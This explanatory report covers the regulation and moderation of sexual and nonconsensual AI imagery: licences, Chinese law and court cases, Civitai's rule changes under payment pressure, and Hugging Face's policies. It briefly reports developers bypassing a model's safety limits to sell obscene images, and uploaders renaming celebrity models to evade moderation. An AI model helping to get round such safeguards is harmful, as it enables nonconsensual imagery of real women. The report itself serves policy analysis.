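The OpenRAIL licences' ban on disparaging others is vague enough that a cautious company may read it as a ban on satire, while a careless one may ignore it. Tencent's clause on the moral standards of other countries is even vaguer. Broad terms can also deter useful work, such as testing a model's safeguards against NCII. Klyman cites research finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its policies. Stricter enforcement would not necessarily help, because a developer would have to monitor its users closely to catch every breach, which would reduce their privacy.

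Use restrictions also conflict with the usual meaning of "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely accepted definition, does not approve licences that forbid particular fields of use. Apache 2.0 qualifies (European Open Source AI Index, *Wan*, 2026), but the initiative has not approved the licence for FLUX.2 [dev] (European Open Source AI Index, 2026). Stability AI's *License Update* presented the company's Community License as part of a renewed commitment to "core open source principles". The Hugging Face user JLouisBiz called this wrong and deceptive in *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License*.

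The disagreement affects people who adapt models. The maker of a Stable Diffusion fine-tune has to pass on the original restrictions, so a standard open-source licence is not enough. Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD* was written for such models, and it states that its list of prohibited uses means it is not a free software licence. A developer who wants to meet the open-source definition has to drop all use restrictions and rely instead on the model's safeguards, the hubs and the law.

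Henderson and Lemley argue that legislators, not companies, should distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones. The argument is strong for NCII and CSAM, because a statute can apply to every user, whichever model they choose, and can give victims rights that no licence gives them. It is a weaker objection to Stability AI's ban on lawful sexual content. A company may have good reasons not to want its product used for pornography, even where the law allows it, and it can still refuse to do business with people who ignore its wishes.

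## How do the content rules of Chinese and Western labs differ?

Chinese and Western rules differ mainly in what companies may offer through their own services. A public image generator in China may not produce pornography of any kind, whereas most Western countries allow adult pornography and let each company decide whether to permit it. Most of this difference disappears once a company publishes a model's weights. Neither Alibaba's licence for Wan nor Black Forest Labs' licence for the smallest FLUX.2 models has rules on sexual content.

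### Chinese criminal law

Chinese criminal law restricts pictures based on how explicit they are, regardless of whether the people in them consented. The National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) makes it a crime to produce, copy, publish, sell or distribute pornographic material for profit. The maximum sentence is normally three years in prison, but rises to ten years in serious cases and to life in especially serious ones. People who distribute such material without seeking profit face up to two years if the circumstances are serious. The law exempts medical works and erotic art of artistic value.

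The same offence therefore covers a picture of an invented adult and a nudified photograph of a real woman. Material that shows sexual acts by someone under 18 brings a heavier punishment under the *Interpretation of Some Questions on Concretely Applicable Law in Handling Criminal Cases* (2004), issued jointly by the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's top prosecuting body. But the Criminal Law's articles on pornography do not punish someone who makes a picture at home, seeks no profit from it and never shares it, whatever it shows, though other Chinese laws might.

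The 2004 ruling also makes online pornography a crime for people seeking profit once it reaches 200 pictures, 20 videos or 10,000 yuan of income. Five times any of these amounts makes the case serious, and 25 times makes it especially serious. The picture and video thresholds are twice as high for people who distribute without seeking profit. An image generator can make enough pictures in a day to exceed all the picture thresholds.

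A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, applied these rules to an AI service that sold sexual chat and pictures, according to *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a report in 法治日报 (*Legal Daily*). Six people, led by a former AI programmer at a large games company, had bypassed the safety limits of an existing model. The service made more than 370,000 still and 6,000 animated pictures, and took about $24,000 from users. Examiners checked 12,500 of the still pictures and judged more than 9,000 obscene.

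The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a system that the defendants had built and controlled, and that the defendants were therefore the producers. It sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

The examiners found far more than 5,000 obscene pictures. Under a literal reading of the 2004 thresholds, that would have made the case "especially serious", with a minimum sentence of ten years. The court treated it as "serious" instead, which fits the income of about 170,000 yuan, 17 times the basic threshold. Zhu Zhanglin, one of the court's judges, told 法治日报 that courts should make some allowance for the large quantities that AI can easily produce.

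A better-known case in Shanghai involved a chatbot that wrote text. Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reports that the two developers had given the model standing instructions that allowed explicit sexual content. They reviewed the backgrounds of the chatbot's characters but not the conversations. In a random sample of 150 paying users, 141 had received obscene passages. The trial court sentenced one developer to four years and the other to one and a half years.

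On 3 December 2026 an appeal court upheld both sentences but changed the offence from producing obscene material to producing and distributing it, according to a defence lawyer quoted in 百姓关注's *国内首例AI服务涉黄案二审宣判AI涉黄案二审判决修改被告人罪名* (2026). The change may also matter for image services, since it suggests that a company can distribute pornography just by sending it to the user who asked for it.

Prosecutions have not removed these services from the Chinese market. Police in Jinhua detained eight people over a group that sold made-to-order obscene pictures of anime characters, and found several AI models and databases the group had used. *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026) adds that the state broadcaster found paid AI pornography software widely available, along with tutorials on making such images without detection. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports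 that a national campaign has removed 5.61 million items and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign also covers false information and impersonation, and the figures do not show how much of the material was sexual.

### Rules for AI services in China

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, forbid obscene content and make a company that runs an image generator responsible for what its service generates, as if it were the producer. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law, for example by suspending their accounts.

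The measures separately protect people's image, reputation, privacy and personal information. Unlike the criminal ban on obscenity, these protections give a woman grounds of her own to object if someone nudifies her photograph.

Providers must also use training data from lawful sources. According to the European Open Source AI Index, Alibaba has published no explicit description of Wan's data sources, so outsiders cannot check whether it complied.

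A national standard gives more detailed instructions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the draft (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*) and said its main aim was to prevent output that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography and criticism of the Party. In its introduction to the final version (CSET, *Cybersecurity Technology*), CSET doubted whether regulators could enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

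China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must visibly label pictures and videos that could mislead the public, and add a hidden label to the file's metadata identifying the provider and the item. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then tell them their responsibilities and keep records for at least six months. Social networks and other sites that host users' posts must check for hidden labels and warn viewers.

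Labelling does not make an obscene picture legal. It could help police trace a nudified photograph to the service that made it, if nobody has removed the metadata. It helps the woman in the photograph much less, because she suffers even when every viewer knows the picture is fake.

### Do these rules apply to weights downloaded abroad?

The content rules of Chinese and Western labs are mostly the same. The Interim Measures apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China, including those offered through an API, but do not mention publishing weights. Someone in the United States who downloads Alibaba's Wan model and runs it at home is not using a Chinese service, and Alibaba cannot block an image or suspend the user.

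The final text is narrower than the draft. Three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun explain in *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023) that the government responded to public comments by excluding research, development and use that does not involve a service for the mainland public. A separate article lets the authorities block foreign services that break Chinese rules. No article covers services or models that Chinese companies export.

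A company in China that builds a public app on Wan becomes the provider and takes on all the duties, while a person there who runs the model privately does not. The law therefore regulates the operator of the service, who may have no connection with the lab that trained the model.

The labelling rules have the same limit. They require services to add labels, so a picture made with a model running on a home computer does not need one when it is generated. The rules also forbid anyone to remove a label maliciously or to supply tools for doing so, but this ban does not apply to a picture that never had a label. The user must still declare the picture as AI-generated when posting it on a Chinese platform.

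The Yuyao case suggests that people in China cannot avoid the criminal ban simply by running a pornographic service on a foreign site. A Chinese court convicted the defendants even though they had launched their service on a foreign platform. They were within reach of Chinese police, and 法治日报 does not report where their customers lived.

The case gives much less reason to think that a lab commits a crime by publishing a general model. The court relied on the defendants' control over the output, which a lab loses when someone downloads the weights. Zhu also said that ordinary generative models, with their safety filters, are not criminal tools in themselves. The 2004 ruling treats people who knowingly provide servers, storage or payment services to a pornography business as accomplices. But a lab can know that some strangers will misuse its model without knowing of any particular crime, and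 the ruling does not list software among the forms of help.

The legal position of someone who makes a sexual LoRA is less certain. Selling one from China has a similar purpose to the Yuyao business, but the buyer decides what to make with the file. The seller would be easier to prosecute for the sample pictures on the sales page, since those are ordinary obscene images.

### Western companies make their own rules

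Because adult pornography is generally lawful in Western countries, companies can choose whether to allow it, and they have chosen differently.

Stability AI bans content relating to sexual acts both on its own services and in the use of its newer weights. By contrast, the licence for Black Forest Labs' larger FLUX.2 models allows lawful adult pictures, but the company filters nudity out of the training data, so the models may draw pornography badly.

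Closed services differ as much. OpenAI shelved its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT although no law required this, whereas xAI restricted Grok's image feature only after the scandal over sexualised pictures of women and girls.

As these examples show, a Western company can change its position quickly. OpenAI could revive its plan for an adult mode, and Stability AI could drop its ban by editing the web page that states it. Alibaba could not lawfully offer an adult mode to the public in China, even if its customers wanted one.

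### What model hubs forbid

Wang and colleagues compared the written policies of seven model hubs. In the table below, "yes" means that a hub prohibits or restricts the content. Their comparison does not distinguish between the two, so a hub that only requires an age warning could be marked "yes" along with one that has a complete ban. The last row gives the number of models on each hub in their survey. The survey also covers copyright infringement, violence and other restricted uses.

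| Content | Civitai | Hugging Face | LiblibAI | ModelScope | SeaArt | Shakker | TensorArt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likenesses of real people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minors in sexual contexts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Coercive or illegal sexual acts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Explicit anatomy, bodily fluids and fetishes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
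| Sexualised poses, camera angles and props | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realistic sexual content | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Models in the survey | 10,678 | 621 | 1,708 | 20 | 806 | 1,015 | 781 |

All seven hubs restrict models of real people, so Chinese and Western hubs differ mainly over fictional and consensual adult content. LiblibAI, ModelScope and SeaArt restrict even suggestive poses, which Chinese criminal law does not clearly forbid. Lei Jiamao, a lawyer quoted by Cao, points out that much AI-generated sexual content may not be explicit enough to count as obscene under that law.

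Criminal law applies to Shakker and TensorArt whatever their policies contain, so their surprising entries for minors do not mean that they are allowed to host CSAM. A general ban on illegal content might also cover CSAM without mentioning minors.

A hub with a strict policy may still have many such models. LiblibAI and ModelScope restrict the same sexual content, but the survey found 85 times as many models on LiblibAI. LiblibAI restricts 16 of the 17 uses that the researchers looked for, and only four models in the whole survey advertised the remaining one. Apart from classification errors, LiblibAI's own rules therefore restrict nearly all of the 1,708 models that the survey found there. The same is not true of Civitai, whose rules are looser.

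ModelScope's total of 20 models could be due to strict enforcement, or to hobbyists seldom using the hub for this purpose. The search terms may also have missed models with Chinese descriptions, though that problem would affect LiblibAI as well.

LiblibAI had nearly three times as many of these models as Hugging Face but fewer than half the downloads. Its models averaged 117 downloads each, against 699 on Hugging Face and 1,549 on Civitai. Multiplying these averages by the number of models gives roughly 200,000 downloads for LiblibAI, 430,000 for Hugging Face and 16.5 million for Civitai. These totals understate use, perhaps by more on some hubs than on others, because some people use models on a hub's website without downloading them.

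Much of the material on the hubs with stricter policies on sexual content comes from elsewhere. Of SeaArt's 806 models, 749 were labelled as copies from Civitai, which has looser rules. LiblibAI labelled 387 of its models as copies without naming the source.

Wang and colleagues also found 40 models for pornography and deepfakes on LiblibAI and Shakker that advertised a service for creating and running social media accounts in bulk. The models had the same contact details, which a moderator could have searched for.

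Some uploaders seem to expect Chinese hubs to act faster against political content than sexual content. Four developers on other hubs added 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of 12 models to discourage copying, since a copy on a strictly moderated site might be removed automatically. This shows what the developers believed about moderation, but it doesn't show how well the tactic worked.

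### How people adopted Wan 2.1

Alibaba (2025) announced on 26 February that anyone could download four versions of its video model, Wan 2.1, from Hugging Face or its own platform, ModelScope. Two could animate a single picture. The smallest version could make a five-second clip on an ordinary laptop in about four minutes.

Hobbyists were making pornography with the model about 24 hours later, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*. They had shared dozens of short clips, and Civitai already offered at least two sexual adaptations with hundreds of downloads each. Users of a Telegram channel for NCII praised the new model, and one compared it favourably with Hunyuan, the video model that Tencent had released in December. The report does not document any NCII made with Alibaba's model.

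The speed of Wan's adoption is not very remarkable, because hobbyists already had the software, the training pictures and the habit of sharing add-ons. One of the early adaptations was labelled for both Wan and Hunyuan. In 2022, when far fewer of these tools existed, people needed only weeks to start making explicit pictures with Stable Diffusion. Wan's adoption shows that a lab has almost no time to correct a mistake after releasing weights, but it is little evidence of how careful Alibaba had been beforehand.

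### Video generators that Chinese companies host

A company that runs its own video service can block a prompt or a finished clip, so it has less excuse. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* found that several video generators, most of them from Chinese companies, lacked the most basic safeguards against nonconsensual intimate imagery. People had used PixVerse, among other services, to make such videos. They needed only one picture of a person and a sentence describing a sexual act.

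Most of the videos came from mainstream services whose makers had raised millions of dollars, rather than from open models on home computers. These companies could have used known methods to filter their output. Hany Farid, an expert on synthetic media at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that filtering finished images was by then fairly standard, and cited OpenAI's DALL-E as a service with good safeguards.

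The investigation is good evidence that people were abusing these services, but it does not measure how often each one blocked a sexual request or show that Chinese companies are worse as a group. Users look for services that will fulfil their requests, so a community's favourites will be those with weak filters, and companies with effective filters will hardly appear there. A large American company later made the same mistake with Grok on a far larger scale.

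### Are Chinese labs strict at home and permissive abroad?

Claims about how Chinese and Western labs' content rules differ often compare a service in China with model weights available abroad, rather than comparing services with services or weights with weights. Alibaba put the same Wan 2.1 files on ModelScope, its Chinese hub, and on Hugging Face. A user in Hangzhou could therefore adapt the model as freely as a user in Chicago, although selling the resulting pornography would be a crime in Hangzhou. ModelScope's policy restricts sexual models uploaded there, but Wan 2.1's Apache 2.0 licence lets users make such models and share them elsewhere.

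The claim fits hosted services better. Chinese law requires a service for the Chinese public to prevent obscene output, and journalists found users of English-language communities making NCII with Chinese companies' services. A proper test would send the same requests to the domestic and foreign versions of one company's service. Until that is done, it remains quite possible that the filters are also weak at home, given the broadcaster's findings about paid pornography software.

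On paper, Tencent is stricter abroad than many Western labs, because its licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0 excludes some countries and has a clause on other countries' moral standards.

Western models are also widely adapted for sexual use. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, about 95% of the models with a stated base descended from Stable Diffusion or FLUX, which both originally came from European labs. Chinese models dominate only in video, where Wan and Hunyuan made nearly three-quarters of the clips in the 4chan study. Their dominance there may reflect the quality of the models as much as any lack of care by their developers.

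Foreign models also cause problems in China. Cao reports that the chatbot in the Shanghai case used another company's foreign model. He Yanzhe, a Chinese cybersecurity expert, warned on state television that foreign software may escape the content review that domestic apps must undergo.

Claims about motive have much less support. Alibaba said it released Wan so that more businesses could use AI, and in the same announcement it advertised the more than 100,000 models that others had built from its Qwen family. This is evidence that Alibaba wants people to adapt its models, but not that it wants them to make pornography. The company also reported filtering sexual content out of Wan's training data, which would be odd if it hoped to attract people who make pornography. It did not immediately answer 404 Media's questions, but that could reflect indifference, legal caution or a busy press office.

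Chinese labs may also care less about victims abroad because their own regulators do not ask about them, but that would be hard to prove without internal documents. A simpler explanation is that China holds a company responsible for what its service generates for the Chinese public but has no comparable rule for published weights, so a lab can obey Chinese law and still release a model that anyone may adapt. Western labs have had much the same freedom, and several released such models earlier.

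## Why did Civitai change its rules, and what did it remove?

Civitai changed its rules mainly because it risked losing card payments. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of sexual fetish content, and in May it banned all models and pictures of real people, even innocent ones. Journalists had reported abuse on the site since 2023, but Civitai had responded with narrower rules and filters that left tens of thousands of models of real people available. By late 2026 it ran two sites, one of which allowed adult content.

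### Judging a model by what it might produce

Moderators can judge a picture by looking at it. A model is harder to judge because, as Gorwa and Veale argue, it both contains content and is an open-ended tool. It contains content in that it can reproduce things from its training data, such as a face, sometimes by combining details from many pictures. But its users decide what to make with it, and they may make things its developer did not anticipate.

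Gorwa and Veale describe three standards that a hub could apply. It could judge a model by its intended use, which moderators can infer from the title and description. It could judge by realised use, once it learns that people have misused the model. Or it could judge by potential use, meaning what people could or probably will do with the model. These standards resemble legal liability based on intent, on knowledge, and on the outcome regardless of fault. Intended use is the easiest to assess, because the other two require a hub to monitor or predict events outside its own site.

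A hub that judged models by their potential uses might remove a LoRA of an actress even if all its sample pictures show her clothed, because a user can combine it with a sexual checkpoint. But the same reasoning would also count against the checkpoint and many base models.

A hub can avoid much of this difficulty by banning all models of real people, as Civitai did after two and a half years. Moderators then only have to decide whether a model reproduces a real person, which is usually easier than predicting how strangers will use it.

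The law is unsettled on when a model counts as an image. British law on CSAM covers data that someone can convert into a realistic indecent image of a child, and Gorwa and Veale think some generative models would meet this definition. For intimate images of adults, they leave open whether a model becomes equivalent to an image as soon as it can produce that image, or only when someone publishes a prompt that produces it.

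### Early rules and the break with OctoML

Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. Its staff said they had copied their terms of service from a standard hosting agreement and that none of them were lawyers. In mid-2023 the company banned pictures of real people in sexual or suggestive contexts, but still allowed models of real people. Human moderators were supposed to review new pictures made with these models. According to Gorwa and Veale, this seemed to happen only if the uploader had marked the model as representing a real person, which anyone who wanted to make non-consensual intimate imagery had an obvious reason to avoid doing.

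In November 2023 Civitai extended its content rules to images that users generated on its website, apparently even if they never posted them. Some users responded by downloading models that depict celebrities before the company could remove them.

Civitai's next changes followed reporting on OctoML, a cloud computing company that generated the pictures people requested on Civitai's website. In December 2023 the news site 404 Media reported on leaked messages in which OctoML executives said that some of these pictures "could be categorized as child pornography".

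404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that Civitai then began blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. It also introduced an embedding, a small file that steers a model's output, to keep children out of sexual pictures. Civitai applied it whenever its software detected a mature theme in a prompt, and users could not turn it off. OctoML went on to block all sexual pictures, including those of invented adults, and soon ended its contract with Civitai.

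404 Media tested the name filter and found that it blocked sexual pictures of some celebrities but not others. Both of Civitai's measures applied only to its own image generator, so a user could still download a model of a celebrity and run it on their own computer.

After losing OctoML's service, Civitai told users to complain to OctoML. Within days, it announced that it had found a possible replacement and that sexual images might return the next day. Many companies rent out computing power, so a hub can usually replace one that refuses to serve it.

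Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, had argued that less than 20% of the site's content was rated PG-13 or above. That figure is hard to reconcile with the site's own records, in which Wagner and Cetinic found that 41% of new images were already rated above PG in January 2023. Maier may have been counting something other than images, such as models.

### Paid requests for models and pictures

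In autumn 2023 Civitai also began letting users pay one another for custom work. A user could post a request, called a bounty, and offer a reward in Buzz, the site's virtual currency. Other users then competed to fulfil the request. Buzz cost a dollar per 1,000 units.

Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 requests posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. They collected each page once with explicit pictures blurred, to record Civitai's ratings, and once unblurred, to record the pictures' addresses. They classed a request as "not safe for work" if any of its example pictures was rated R or higher. They then used a language model, GPT-4.1, to find any remaining requests that asked for explicit content in words.

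By this definition, 48% of all requests and 69% of requests for video were not safe for work. The overall weekly share rose throughout the period and passed 50% by September 2024.

Not all of these requests were for pornography, because Civitai's R rating also covers graphic violence and adult themes. The researchers ran the example pictures through OpenAI's moderation software, which flagged sexual content in 1,092 requests, or 23% of those with pictures. The true share of sexual requests is probably between the two figures, because the study reports these flags only for pictures and the software is less strict than Civitai's ratings.

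The researchers found 323 requests for real people, about 7% of the total. Of these, 289 were for women, most often actresses, and 31 were for men. Only 24 were openly sexual, but this is probably an undercount. GPT-4.1 refused to process the most explicit pictures, so for requests that Civitai had rated as explicit, the researchers gave it only the title and description. A request that showed a celebrity's photograph without naming her could therefore have been missed.

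The rewards were small, averaging $6.00 for explicit requests and $5.30 for others. Recorded payments for the whole period came to about $27,000, though comments on the site suggest that some users also paid one another privately. About 62% of requests were for a LoRA, which can keep producing pictures long after the sale, and 30% were for finished pictures.

Civitai placed a notice on some requests for real people, stating that it permitted only non-sexual, non-commercial images and that the person depicted could ask for the request to be removed. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests but only 58% of the sexual ones. The second figure is imprecise because there were only 24 sexual requests, about ten of which had no notice.

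In August 2024 Civitai banned requests for content depicting real people. Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests, including sexual ones, were still on the site when they wrote their paper more than a year later. They do not report how many of these requests were posted before the ban, so their finding is better evidence that Civitai failed to remove old requests than that it kept accepting new ones. Even an old page can still display a woman's name and photographs beside a request for sexual images of her.

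Four requests were supposedly for images of the requester or the requester's spouse. In one case, the requester did not say the woman in the pictures was his wife until other users questioned whether the request was ethical. Civitai gave her no way to confirm that she had agreed.

### The bans of 2025

404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported the first large change, in April 2025. Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, and fetishes involving nappies or bodily fluids. It also banned pictures of guns pointed at people and of "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. Civitai kept models of real people but made them harder to find and stopped users from earning money with them.

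Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), an account of its moderation that year, later confirmed that the company had added the new categories "to meet the needs of payment processors". New software let Civitai put the rules into effect within hours, where its old system would have taken weeks.

Despite these concessions, Civitai lost its card processor the following month, and from 23 May users could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

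Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the removal of all models and images of real people. The ban applied to both celebrities and private individuals. It included fully clothed pictures and fan art that showed a film character with the actor's face, such as Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Uploaders had a short time to retrieve their files. Civitai described the ban as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", and said it had to finish the removal that week.

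Civitai also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed a few days earlier. But that law covers intimate images, so it gave Civitai no reason to delete a portrait of a clothed actor, and platforms had another year to comply with its removal rule. The payment partners' demand explains why the ban was so broad and why Civitai acted so quickly.

Civitai did not announce how many models it was removing. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity" the previous December, 80% of them LoRAs. Only 46 of these also had the tag "nsfw", so a ban on models labelled as sexual would have missed nearly all of them.

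404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the change would make it significantly harder to create NCII, "at least temporarily". That caveat was reasonable, because users copied many of the models to Hugging Face and to archives. In July Civitai also removed Stability AI's newer models from its generator to comply with a change in the company's policy.

### How payment companies exert pressure

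Visa and Mastercard set rules for the banks that accept card payments on behalf of businesses, and rarely deal with a website directly. Those banks, or the payment processors that work with them, set conditions for each site. If a site breaks the rules, the card network can fine the bank, which can pass on the cost or close the site's account. A processor earns a small fee on each payment but could face a large penalty, so it may refuse content that the network's rules allow.

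Consent is a particular problem for models of real people. Since 2021, Mastercard has required banks to ensure that adult sites have documented consent from the people they show. A LoRA trained on photographs that a stranger collected online has no such documentation. Civitai did not name its payment partners or say which rule they relied on, so it is unclear whether a card network required the ban or a processor was being cautious.

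Civitai could not replace card payments as easily as it had replaced OctoML, because another processor would have been subject to the same card networks and most customers expect to pay by card. In its account of 2025, Civitai said that the combination of user-made AI content and open model sharing had worried even processors that specialise in risky businesses. Gorwa and Veale had suggested in 2024 that governments and campaigners might pressure badly run hubs by making it harder for them to receive payments.

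According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, another hub, Tensor.Art, also cited payment processors when it announced that it was "temporarily" restricting models and posts that were pornographic or depicted real celebrities.

### One company, two sites

Civitai became able to accept card payments again by separating its adult content from the rest. In August 2025 it launched Civitai Green, a filtered view of the site without adult material. In October it made Civitai Green a separate service with its own version of Buzz, which people could buy by card through the payment company Stripe.

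TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* reports that in April 2026 Civitai made its main .com site safe for work and moved all mature content to a sister site ending in .red, largely because of payment processors. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, an advertisement for a competing service, states that the .red site accepts only cryptocurrency.

Both sites were operating in November 2026, according to the company's announcements in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). That month Civitai began letting uploaders give a model a different title, description and cover picture on each site. Software checks the .com listing for mature content, but does not check what the model can produce. The files, downloads and reviews are the same on both sites, so the same LoRA can have a harmless page on one and an explicit page on the other.

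Civitai's generator is easier to control because the company can inspect each prompt and picture. It blocks mature images on the .com site. On the .red site, it puts an "SFW only" badge on base models whose licences forbid such images.

In October 2026, Civitai added a ban on violence against minors to its terms of service. On the .com site, the new terms also explicitly prohibited sexual content involving minors "in any style", which includes cartoons. This mainly made the wording clearer, because Civitai's rules had already banned cartoon child abuse images in 2023. The company also introduced an appeals form for removed models and banned accounts.

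Civitai enforces these rules with a more elaborate system than the filters of 2023. It scans text and images, looks for celebrities' faces, and uses tools from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to find CSAM. It has also committed to assessing its own generative models for their potential to produce CSAM.

Users help by rating pictures in a game, and the company reports millions of ratings a month. Under rules introduced in November 2026, most players who earn rewards get 0.25 Buzz or slightly more per correct vote. At the lowest of these rates and the old price of Buzz, a player would need 4,000 correct votes to earn a dollar's worth. Civitai's account of the system includes no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much any of these checks catches.

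Some recent changes seem to make abuse harder to spot. Captions can reveal whom or what a LoRA is meant to depict, but in October 2026 Civitai stopped checking the ones users write for training pictures on its website. It still checks the trigger word. In November it opened another service, besides bounties, for commissioning work such as LoRAs, and it holds the buyer's payment until the buyer accepts the result. As with bounties, moderators will have to find out whether a request concerns a real person, and people who want such a model now have good reason to hide that.

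### Was payment pressure a good way to change the rules?

Pressure from payment companies led Civitai to ban celebrity models after two years of reporting and written rules had failed to stop them. Civitai had banned sexual pictures of real people in 2023, but users uploaded almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024 alone. It banned all such models within days of losing its card processor. Payment companies also gave Civitai a lasting reason to moderate, since it says Stripe agreed to serve Civitai Green because of its moderation system.

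404 Media's journalists may still deserve much of the credit. They had repeatedly shown that people were using Civitai to make NCII, and payment companies would have had less reason to worry about the site without that publicity.

But under the same pressure, Civitai also removed lawful material. A drawing of invented adults in a hypnosis fantasy wrongs no specific person, and most fan art of Indiana Jones is harmless. In April, Civitai banned hypnosis fantasies outright but left models of real women available for download. If the payment companies wanted the fantasies banned first, their first concern was embarrassing content rather than content made without consent. Civitai may instead have chosen the sequence itself, because banning a few fetishes would upset fewer of its users than banning models of every celebrity.

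People who make consensual pornography had complained about payment companies long before this. In 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn*, Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry trade association, said Stripe had banned nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in one of the coalition's reports. He called it "a slap in the face" that Stripe was earning money from AI services that exploited sex workers' images. If Stabile is right, payment companies can be strict about sex in general while overlooking the lack of consent that makes NCII harmful.

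The process was also private. Civitai's users learned of the payment partners' demands from Civitai, with a few days' notice, and could not appeal to the companies that made them. A legislature, by contrast, has to publish a law before enforcing it, and people can challenge the law in court. Women whose likenesses were on the site had no say either, and they benefited from the ban in May only because their interests happened to match those of a payment company. Civitai has said it hopes to bring back real-person models once it can verify consent, but the claims about spouses in the bounty study show how difficult that could be.

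Payment companies may also have less influence over Civitai's adult content now than in 2025. If the .red site takes only cryptocurrency, a card processor cannot cut off its income directly. The processor could still threaten to cut off card payments to the .com site, which the same company runs and which depends on them. The effect of that threat would depend on which site earns more.

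## How does Hugging Face handle sexual models and tools?

Hugging Face permits lawful sexual models. It bans sexual content involving minors or made without the consent of the person shown, but it has mostly acted after journalists, users or regulators pointed out a violation. In July 2025 it was hosting more than 5,000 models of real people that Civitai had banned. A year later, researchers found almost no filters on the image tools that run on its website.

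### What the content policy forbids

Hugging Face's content policy bans "underage nudity or any sexual content involving minors", according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an investigation by the AI news site Transformer. It also bans sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", as 404 Media reported. The policy forbids unlawful or intentionally deceptive content too. According to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, it also forbids content that reveals other people's private information without their permission.

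None of these clauses stops someone from uploading a model that draws invented adults having sex. The uploader can add a "not for all audiences" label, which makes visitors click through a warning to see the model's page, according to ConductAtlas. Staff sometimes propose the label, as a Hugging Face employee did for one uploader's page (davanstrien, in *Add not-for-all-audiences tag*). The label helps visitors avoid pictures they don't want to see, but it doesn't protect the people in them, and a model made for NCII would break the rules with or without it.

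The policy is less clear about models of real people. 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly forbids them, but Wang and colleagues list Hugging Face among the hubs that ban or restrict them. Wang and colleagues may have counted the policy's clauses on consent, deception and privacy as restrictions. Someone could use a LoRA of a politician for satire, and two of the models that 404 Media traced depicted Vladimir Putin.

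Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, GitHub judges a project in context, including how its makers configure, market and support it, what its documentation contains and which sites it links to. Moderators can therefore act against a tool that is likely to produce NCII even if its page contains no sexual images.

Under the *Hugging Face Content Policy*, archived by ConductAtlas, the company can remove content or disable access to it, and suspend or close accounts. Users who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to an independent dispute body. To find violations, Hugging Face gave users a button for flagging models, datasets, Spaces and discussions. It has also said it monitors its discussion boards.

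### Storing a model and running one

Hugging Face offers two services that give it very different amounts of control. One is the model repository, where it stores files for people to download. It can inspect the files, the description and any sample pictures, but it cannot control downloaded copies.

A Space lets people use a model in their browser, and most need no coding or installation, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The user uploads a photograph, types an instruction and gets a picture back. Many Spaces are free and run on Hugging Face's computers, so the photograph, the instruction and the result all pass through the company's systems. If the company shuts down a Space, nobody can use it any more.

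In this respect a Space resembles Civitai's image generator. Civitai wrote its generator and checks each request, but a Space's creator writes the code and chooses the model, and Hugging Face has left it to creators to add filters.

Hugging Face had more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) for the European non-profit AI Forensics. Staff could not review that many by hand, though most have nothing to do with editing pictures of people.

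### The re-uploaded models of July 2025

After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, some of its users copied them to Hugging Face. 404 Media found more than 5,000 there that July. The uploaders had named them things like "LORA" and "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them, and a moderator reading only the titles would have no reason to look further.

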